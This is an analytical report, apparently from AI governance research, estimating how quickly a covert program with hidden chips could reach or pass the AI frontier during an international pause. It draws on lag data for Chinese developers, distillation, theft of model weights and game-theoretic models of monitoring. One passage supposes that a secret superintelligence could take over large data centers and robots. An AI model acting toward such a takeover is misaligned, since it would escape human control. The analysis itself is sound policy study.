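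The 64-fold figure is higher than the 11-fold one because it combines inconsistent assumptions. A two-year lag today assumes that algorithms improve about 3x a year. But if the exponent of 0.454 still holds and compute grows 5x a year, algorithms must improve about 20x a year for the time horizon to double every four months. At 20x, the lag today is 1.15 years, and the tasks are again about 11 times shorter. The lag would reach two years, and the difference 64-fold, after about 2.4 years.

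Neither figure is precise. The exponent comes from only two model families, and the team measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally would. The curves also level off slightly among the largest models. If that flattening is real, a shortage of compute reduces capability less at that scale than the exponent implies.

### Which inputs matter most

The central estimate is 4.6 years to reach today's frontier, based on half benefit, 10x progress, an R of 200 and a fixed stock. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

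| Input | Range | Years to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of progress the program gets | Full benefit to own research at square-root pace | 2.3 to 33 |
| Field's algorithmic progress | 50x to 2x a year | 2.7 to 15 |
| Compute ratio (R) | 17 to 500 | 2.5 to 5.4 |
| Growth of the hidden stock | Up 23% a year to down 13% a year | 3.9 to 5.2 |
| Growth of the frontier's compute | Any rate | 4.6 |

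The program's access to other people's research matters most. The range for the field's rate is the 80% interval from Epoch AI's review. MIRI's forecast has the same lower end but extends to 200x, which would shorten the time to two years. Varying R changes the time little, even though its range runs from chip smuggling on the scale of recent years to a program at the bottom of the AI Futures Project's estimate.

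The comparison suggests that an agreement could gain more time by ending open research than by seizing chips. If ending open research moved a program from half benefit to the strong-team case, the time would rise from 4.6 years to 7.8. To gain the same 3.2 years by seizing chips, inspectors would have to find more than 97% of the hidden stock. But limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips, so limiting chips may still be the better measure.

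How fast the hidden chip stock grows matters little in the central case but a great deal when algorithms improve slowly. At the low end of its range, half of the chips fail every five years. For a strong team doing its own research in a field that had been improving at 3x a year, that failure rate extends the wait from 16 years to 29. With research at the square-root pace, a program whose field had been improving at 3x or 6x a year would never reach today's frontier, because its chips would fail faster than its algorithms improved. An agreement that cut off both research and replacement chips could therefore achieve much more than either measure alone.

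The table also treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growing compute budgets account for most of the measured progress in algorithms. If so, freezing the open side's compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. In the central case, if the field's rate fell from 10x to 3x, the covert program's wait would double to 9.6 years.

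Whitfill and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion, since halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they added research staff and let staff keep growing, the horizon's growth still fell by about 45%. Extending today's rate of progress through a long freeze therefore probably overestimates the covert program's progress.

### What the formulas leave out

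The formulas implicitly assume that the covert program divides its compute between experiments and training as open developers do. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. If open developers divided their compute that way, a covert program that put all of its chips into one training run would need 1.3 years if it got the full benefit of better algorithms and 2.6 years if it got half. This is the main reason the central estimate of 4.6 years might be too long.

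The program could also let its training run last longer than a frontier developer would. Beyond some length, though, it would do better to wait and start with improved algorithms. The best length is 1/ln a years, using the program's own rate of progress for a. In the half-benefit case, this is about ten months, which would bring the finished model forward by about five months compared with a run of 100 days.

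*The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy used ten chips, the scenario's covert program could run 50,000 copies. That might be plenty for designing a weapon, but the program would be at a serious disadvantage in economic competition or AI research against developers who could run 200 times as many.

A shortage of staff or data could hold a program back even if it had enough compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that labor has about twice the weight of compute in OpenAI's algorithmic research. *The Closing Window* says that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists high-quality data as another possible bottleneck. It also cites the opposing argument that most algorithmic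 progress makes better use of data, in which case data may not run short.

Most importantly, the formulas apply only to capabilities that somebody has already reached, because the rate of 10x a year includes gains from imitation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related distinction between AI's output per unit of compute on tasks it can do and the share of tasks it can do at all. Reducing the compute needed for training might improve the first much more than the second.

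Under a freeze, this distinction matters once the covert program reaches parity. On Ho and colleagues' scale, another improvement as large as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 requires about 500 times the effective compute. With a fixed stock of compute, all of that increase would have to come from better algorithms. A strong team whose algorithms improved 2x a year would need another nine years. If its algorithms somehow kept improving 10x a year without a better model to copy, it would need 2.7 years.

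## How far behind are real developers with less compute?

Developers with roughly a tenth of the frontier's compute have trailed it by about four to eight months in most recent comparisons. The formula for lag predicts seven to ten months for these developers, so it may slightly overstate the delay. This comparison is an imperfect test of the formula, because these developers work in the open and get help that a covert program might lack.

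### Open-weight and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

The lag appears longer when measured by the gap in scores than by Epoch AI's averages. The gap was 8 points in early 2026, or almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the frontier. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored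 159.4. That release widened the gap in points but did not change when the frontier had passed Kimi's level.

Some open-weight models come from companies with plenty of compute, such as OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies under export controls are therefore a closer match for a covert program than open-weight developers as a group.

### Chinese developers

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

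Estimates for a single model can differ almost as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, roughly matched American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put it at about eight months.

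CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it included two that are not public. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A broader comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. That problem doesn't affect CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

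Newer Chinese models may be slightly closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score on Epoch's index for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and estimated that it lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months. On another popular index, which gives more weight to short coding and agent tasks, the same method gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

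The lag looks longer when measured as the time to match a fixed capability. Extrapolating the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 forecasts that they will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, or about nine months after if Moonshot or Z.ai continues on its own faster trend.

A small percentage gap between US and Chinese models can represent months of work. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as concluding that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But on Epoch's index, 2.7% of a score of 156 is about four points, which the frontier takes three and a half months to gain.

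### Cyberattacks

Governments worry more about particular dangerous skills than about average scores. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

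From these results, UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

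It also cautions that open models may not match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched it by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

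### Running a recent model on a consumer graphics card

A covert program also needs hardware to run its models. In the latest measurement that Epoch AI lists, from August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

This result concerns running a model, not training one. The developer of a small model may have trained it on thousands of chips, and may have needed the outputs of a much larger model to do so. But once the small model is public, a covert program could run it on ordinary graphics cards and keep its AI chips for training.

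### How much less compute Chinese developers have

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The compute ratio R between Anthropic and either company alone was therefore even higher.

Estimates for single training runs also suggest an R of about 10. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's rough guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with 1/86 of the training compute, but Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

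National figures are harder to interpret because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent others abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers. It also cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese developers used only Huawei's chips and American developers only Nvidia's, the ratio of new American to Chinese computing power would be 25 in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The paper also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with these companies and favors tighter controls, but Epoch's independent figures are also consistent with an R of 10.

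### Predicted and observed lag

The table applies the formula with frontier compute growing 5x a year. It assumes that followers get the full benefit of better algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress | Predicted lag, R = 10 | Predicted lag, R = 25 | Predicted lag, R = 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10x a year | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 20x a year | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
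| 60x a year | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |

With an R of 10 and algorithmic progress of 10x a year, the predicted lag equals the seven-month average for Chinese models. With progress of 3x a year, the predicted lag is three months too long. But this comparison isn't enough to determine the true rate, because an R of 25 with progress of 60x a year fits just as well.

DeepSeek's training compute barely changed between its May 2025 version of R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and V3.2, released six months later (4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The two models therefore provide a small test of how a developer progresses with fixed compute. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's score rose by 4.3 points between the two releases, about 60% of the frontier's usual pace. Its lag grew from 5.3 to 7.5 months, or about 0.36 years of added lag each year. For a fixed stock and progress of 10x a year, the formula predicts 59% of the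 frontier's pace and 0.41 years of added lag each year. The close agreement is partly luck, since the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

### Why followers keep up so well

If algorithms improve only 3x a year, something else must explain why Chinese developers trail by seven months rather than ten. Part of the difference may be that benchmarks understate how far behind followers are. If a seven-month lag on public tests were really ten months, the discrepancy would disappear, and that correction is much smaller than the factor of two that *How far behind are open models?* suggests.

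Followers can also copy methods. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design had built a system that came fairly close, using about half the training compute. The team's system scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Likewise, several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and some used several times less training compute.

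Copying lets a follower avoid some of the leader's failed experiments, but the follower still has to do some research of its own. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods, so Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

It considers distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, the more convincing explanation. Distillation seems to reduce the compute needed several-fold. For example, researchers who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. Distillation also needs little data. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic accuses MiniMax, DeepSeek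 and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such data.

A threefold saving would reduce an R of 10 to an effective 3.3. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the predicted lag would fall from ten months to just over five. Applying the same saving to the 10x rate would double-count some gains from imitation, because estimates of catch-up progress already include them.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap but does not close it, for two reasons. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29% on a harder mathematics test after training on R1's outputs, compared with 80% for R1. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model also needs reinforcement learning, and a follower has to do that training itself.

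Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks may show how a follower falls behind when it can't copy a skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's outputs, which would contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks requests for it. This explanation is speculative, though a US official has accused Moonshot of distilling another Anthropic model, Fable. It also doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well, since CAISI found that model only four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

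### What carries over to a covert program

By the formula, the lag should be 2.3 times as long at an R of 200 as at an R of 10, so the observed lag of four to eight months would become nine to 18. The formula alone gives 16 months if progress is 10x a year and 23 months if it is 3x. The estimate of nine to 18 months assumes that a covert program would get as much help from the frontier as Chinese companies do now.

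Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers have stayed a fairly constant distance behind because their overall compute has grown roughly as fast as that of American companies. A covert program with a fixed stock of hidden compute would fall further behind each year, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

Secrecy would also cut off some of the help. Chinese companies recruit openly and can rent chips abroad, and outside researchers study their published models. A covert program would have to recruit quietly, and a foreign cloud company might ask what a large new customer was doing. Querying frontier models would be easier to hide, as the alleged fraudulent accounts suggest. An ordinary company from the same country could also distill a frontier model and release the resulting model.

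As long as developers keep releasing open-weight models, a covert program can download the best one and start about four months behind the closed frontier by Epoch AI's measure, regardless of its R. It would then need compute only to run and improve the model. This option may not last. Epoch notes that Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and an agreement that restricted open development would probably restrict open-weight releases too.

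Leading companies can also withhold their best models, which prevents followers from distilling them and makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then released it only to selected partners.

Developers behind the frontier may also have hidden models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says it is quite possible that China privately has very good models, though he offers no evidence of them. If he is right, comparisons of public models overstate how far the best Chinese program trails.

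A state could also steal a frontier model's weights, while commercial followers have to train their own models. The theft would eliminate the covert program's lag until the frontier advanced. The program could also distill the stolen model more effectively than a company that sees only the model's answers, because with the weights it can compute the probability the model assigns to every possible next word.

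## What do published models of covert AI programs conclude?

Two published models give very different timelines, mostly because they set different targets. The AI Futures Project expects a covert program to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would require going well beyond anything that anyone has built. The economist Li Gan calculates that a country could catch up with a paused leader in 12 months or less, but that country only has to reach a level that the leader has already reached, and it learns from the leader on the way. The two models give similar answers when they have the same target.

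### Why the AI Futures Project expects more than a decade

The AI Futures Project worries about an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the project assumes that China hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't trace and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. According to that account, it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before that AI could undergo an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but presents the account as his own opinion, without the project's endorsement. The project's plan depends on having roughly that much time because it would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

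The team's argument, made in comments and interviews, begins with the shortage of chips. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. He concludes that a covert program running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open programs.

A shortage of chips also slows research. The AI Futures Project estimates, in its *Plan A* follow-up post on open research questions, that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

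The covert program would also gain little from open developers' progress, because under Plan A they would advance mainly by adding chips. The team would like to go further and encourage algorithms that work only at large scale, since these would help only the legal projects.

This part of the argument assumes that the program can't steal a finished model. In the scenario, the participating countries become confident in their protections against theft and resume scaling in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that the date is not essential, since the countries could stay paused for longer, but that they must eventually be able to agree on whether theft is possible. It also wants better estimates of how much a program could gain by distilling open models.

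Finally, the program would be attempting something nobody has achieved, so it could not copy a working example or learn from a leader which approaches fail, as Chinese companies can today.

### A rough reconstruction of the estimate

We can use the team's figure for research compute to check whether "more than a decade" is plausible. If every tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, cutting compute by a factor of R makes progress R^0.78 times slower, because 10^0.78 is about 6.

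The calculation also depends on how long an intelligence explosion would take at full speed. Gan uses a figure of 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. This figure is the time between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The project's published median forecasts for the same period range from 9 to 18 months.

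| Hidden share of world stock | R | Slowdown | Duration if full speed takes 9 months | Duration if full speed takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 33 | 15-fold | 11 years | 23 years |
| 0.75% | 67 | 26-fold | 20 years | 39 years |
| 0.25% | 200 | 62-fold | 46 years | 93 years |

The top row fits Alexander's account well. The longer durations are much less reliable, because they are extrapolated from a judgment about a tenfold difference in compute to a 200-fold one. At the low end of the team's interval, where a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of only 3.5, the program with 1.5% would need 5 to 10 years.

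The table also treats all open research chips as belonging to one developer. If the full-speed case describes one of five equal companies, R for the program with 1.5% of the stock falls to 7, and the duration falls to between three and seven years. The scenario's program, with 0.25%, would still need 13 to 26 years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonably good estimate for a program of the size the project considers likely, but not for the largest it considers possible.

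However, the durations leave out the time the program needs to build an AI that automates engineering. If an agreement began after open developers had built one, the program might start with a copy. The team says covert programs would be much more worrying in that case.

### What the authors are unsure about

The AI Futures Project says that many on its team had different intuitions about covert programs while writing this estimate, and that substantial uncertainty remains.

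In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author described a worrying case. Governments have dismantled the chip industry, and negotiations over how to restart AI are dragging on. By 2040, a covert program with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The author wrote of such cases, "I don't think it's obvious either way how it would go."

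A 10- to 100-fold gain over ten years is only 1.3x to 1.6x a year. That is close to the 1.4x estimated earlier for a strong team doing all its own research in a field that had been improving at 3x a year. The case therefore requires only that the program survive for ten years and keep its chips working, not that it be exceptionally good at research.

### Could a better algorithm make a few chips enough?

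Several readers object that the project puts too much weight on compute. One argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The number of hidden chips would then hardly matter. This reader would restrict what AI researchers can publish, as the United States has done with military radar since the Second World War.

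Another reader compares the hidden chips with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have enough raw speed to run between 1.5 and 6 million brains. This suggests that hardware limits alone don't rule out a covert superintelligence, but it doesn't show when, or whether, anyone will find an algorithm that can match a brain at that speed.

A third participant replies that a small program is unlikely to make such a discovery, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports a similar figure. But a method can need large training runs to show its full value and still take little compute to discover, as the transformer did.

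The project's team replies that Plan A already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. They are reluctant to restrict what researchers can say to each other, partly because that would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant points out that secrecy might not help much against the most capable cheats, because if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm and each could run it secretly.

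### Could the program rediscover what others have given up?

Under Plan A, open developers would give up some lines of research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post asks what would stop a covert program from recreating the forbidden algorithms, and the team doesn't answer this directly in its replies there.

A shortage of compute probably would not stop a covert program from developing better algorithms, since Barnett's catalogue suggests that many improvements take only a few chips to develop. A ban could even help the program by showing which lines of research others considered promising.

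The decade-long estimate allows for some rediscovery, since the author's worrying case includes a 10- to 100-fold gain. The estimate would be wrong if rediscovering methods gave the program gains of 10x a year, the rate the whole field may have been achieving. A small secret staff seems unlikely to match that rate, but a large state program might achieve part of it.

Other critics doubt that governments could slow open research enough. One imagines an Indian company releasing a model slightly smarter than its rivals. The company publishes too little for outsiders to tell why, and regulators are busy with complaints about bias and the environmental effects of data centers. By the time anyone investigates, European and American companies have copied the method. The critic thinks such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and expects governments to be much better at controlling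 chips and factories.

Romeo Dean, who helped write the scenario, seems to accept part of this criticism. Another commenter reports that he agreed in a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Requiring companies to publish their research would not be enough by itself. If regulators failed, a covert program would no longer depend mainly on its own research.

Some critics instead think the project exaggerates the danger. One estimates a more than 70% chance that spies would uncover a covert program with 100,000 chips, and expects other countries to bomb it if the agreement mattered enough to them. The same critic doubts that a secret superintelligence could do much without factories, robots and more chips, all of which would be hard to hide. Plan A is weaker on this point than a ban on advanced chips, because it leaves large data centers and many robots for such an AI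 to take over. These objections concern whether a program would survive and what it could do with its AI, not how long it would need if nobody found it.

### Gan's follower

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower, instead of a hidden project within one of them. The follower learns from the leader as well as doing its own research. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's monthly progress is:

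dF/dt = q + δ·(F* − F)

Here F is the follower's capability and F* is the leader's. The follower's own research contributes q, which rises with its compute and the quality of its existing AI. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the follower's gap to the leader each month. This term drops to zero if the follower overtakes the leader.

Suppose that the leader halts when the gap is G, and that q stays constant. Gan shows that the follower catches up after:

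t = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/q)

An invented example shows why this takes longer than the follower's original lag. The gap is 100 units and the follower advances 16.7 units a month, so it is six months behind. Diffusion provides 13.3 of those monthly units, and the follower's own research provides 3.3.

After the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take if it kept up this speed, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. After six months, the follower still has 31 units to go and is advancing at only 7.5 units a month. The last part of the gap takes longest because there is little left to copy, so the follower has to rely on its own slow research.

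Gan's model assumes that a follower would take 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggested that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year. Gan chose a lag of six months, then set the follower's own research and its rate of diffusion so that the model would reproduce that figure. In the full version, where the follower's compute and AI improve over time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

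That share depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the constant-speed version, it would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Gan did not measure diffusion separately.

In the model, a leader can slow down without being overtaken, as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader can do this by spending just 0.86% of its compute on capability research.

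### Why the catch-up time falls during a pause

If both countries pause but keep adding chips, the gap between them stays the same, but a follower that breaks the agreement later can do its own research faster. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research doubles every year. Under these assumptions, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

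Inspectors then have less time to respond. If they took ten months to discover a secret advance, they would be in time at the start of the pause but more than a month too late one year into it.

The catch-up time is also shorter if the follower relies more on its own research, which, unlike diffusion, doesn't fade as the gap closes. Gan tests this by reducing diffusion and increasing the follower's own research so that its initial speed stays the same. With no diffusion, a follower that trails by six months catches up in exactly six months. If it also has as much research compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

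Chinese developers fall between these cases. Their R is about 10, so if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, their own research would run at about 32% of the leader's speed. The nearest cases in Gan's results, at 27% and 42%, have catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months. The 12-month figure may therefore be too long for a rival as strong as China is now.

### How long an agreement could last

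Gan combines the catch-up time with a game in which each country can either observe a pause or secretly advance. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both observe the pause and 1.0 in an open race. If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race.

Inspections can change this if they are likely enough to expose a secret advance in time. Suppose inspectors would uncover an advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which it can still respond. The chance of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country caught cheating falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. It therefore has no reason to cheat as long as:

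*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Compared with a race, the gain from an undiscovered advance is the 2.2 and the gain from cooperation is the 1.5. A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring.

Gan also assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Since cooperation raises that payoff by only 1.5 compared with a race, neither country will accept monitoring that makes more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a country has less time to respond, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers its payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

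| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, so cooperation is not a possible outcome of the game after that. Even before then, racing is also possible, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

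Deterrence in this sense leaves a large risk, because the minimum monitoring it requires would expose only 32% of secret advances in time. The other 68% would succeed, and countries comply only because an attempt isn't worth the risk on average. A government that wanted to stop nearly every attempt would need far more monitoring.

### How much weight Gan's dates can bear

The 18.9-month figure depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and describes the calibration as illustrative. The work is a single-author preprint. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

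The date is sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement could begin. A response that took two months to organize would bring the date forward to month 10.9, as would compute that doubled every three months instead of every six.

Gan derives only the follower's window from the model, and assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that 12-month window also shrank as the leader's compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

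The game's payoffs also assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, compared with 80% in the AI Futures Project's simulated scenario. At the higher risk, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation could then last only until month 10.4.

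Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. In the calibrated model, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader after a year. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead before then.

The direction of Gan's result is more robust than the date. In every case tested where a country has some time to respond, that time is shorter after two years of pause than at the start. This follows from the assumption that compute keeps growing. Kokotajlo similarly says, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, that if an agreement broke down after years of building data centers, developers might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute.

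### Both programs in one equation

Gan's follower catches up quickly because the leader has already done most of the work. The follower can use the chips of a whole country, but size alone does not explain the contrast between the models. Gan calculates that the follower's own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it, which is equivalent to an R of 58 and within the range for covert programs.

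Gan's equation also gives the time a program would need to catch up with a halted leader and then pass it. In the next table, every program starts six months behind a leader that halts at 0, the level of automated engineering. The third column gives the time to reach the leader, and the last gives the additional time to reach 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Diffusion helps only until the program reaches the leader.

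| Program | Compute | Time to the leader's level | Further time to the top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower | Doubles every six months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Gan's follower | Fixed | 15 months | 20 years |
| Hidden 1.5% of world stock (R = 33) | Fixed | 13 months | 15 years |
| Plan A scenario's program (R = 200) | Fixed | 20 months | 37 years |

Gan's equation also gives more than a decade with the AI Futures Project's compute assumptions and more distant target, even though Gan expects a compute shortage to slow research less. In Gan's model, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 3.2, slightly below the AI Futures Project's 80% interval.

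The first two rows show that the result depends heavily on whether a program can keep adding chips. In Gan's model, the follower installs its chips legally and openly during the pause, then breaks the agreement by using them for forbidden research. A covert program has to hide the chips themselves, so it can't expand nearly as easily. The three-year figure therefore applies to a country that misuses its declared data centers, and the longer figures apply to a program limited to a hidden stock of chips.

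The times that Gan's equation gives for reaching the leader's level are probably too short for a covert program, because diffusion in the equation doesn't depend on the follower's compute. A country with no chips would still close half of the gap in six and a half months. That simplification may be acceptable for a large national program, which has enough chips to use most of what it learns. But a program with a two-hundredth of the frontier's compute could learn a method immediately and still have too few chips for the training run. For that program, the earlier central estimate of 4.6 years to reach today's frontier is more realistic than 20 months, because it accounts for the compute each model requires.

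## Would AI that does AI research shorten or lengthen the lag?

AI that does AI research would probably shorten the time a covert program needs to reach a fixed capability, because copies of a model could do the work of researchers the program can't hire. But open developers could run far more copies and experiments. Unless an agreement held them back, the program would fall further behind them in capability, even if its lag in months stayed the same.

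The rates of algorithmic progress in the earlier sections, such as 10x a year, mostly come from a period when people did the research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the research, those rates could be much too low. But IFP points out that full automation may only keep the current trend going, which would happen if improvements became harder to find as fast as AI added research effort.

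### How much of the research AI does now

By November 2026, AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, while people still had most of the ideas. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. Writing code is only part of research. On a broader measure, also from the company, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

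OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

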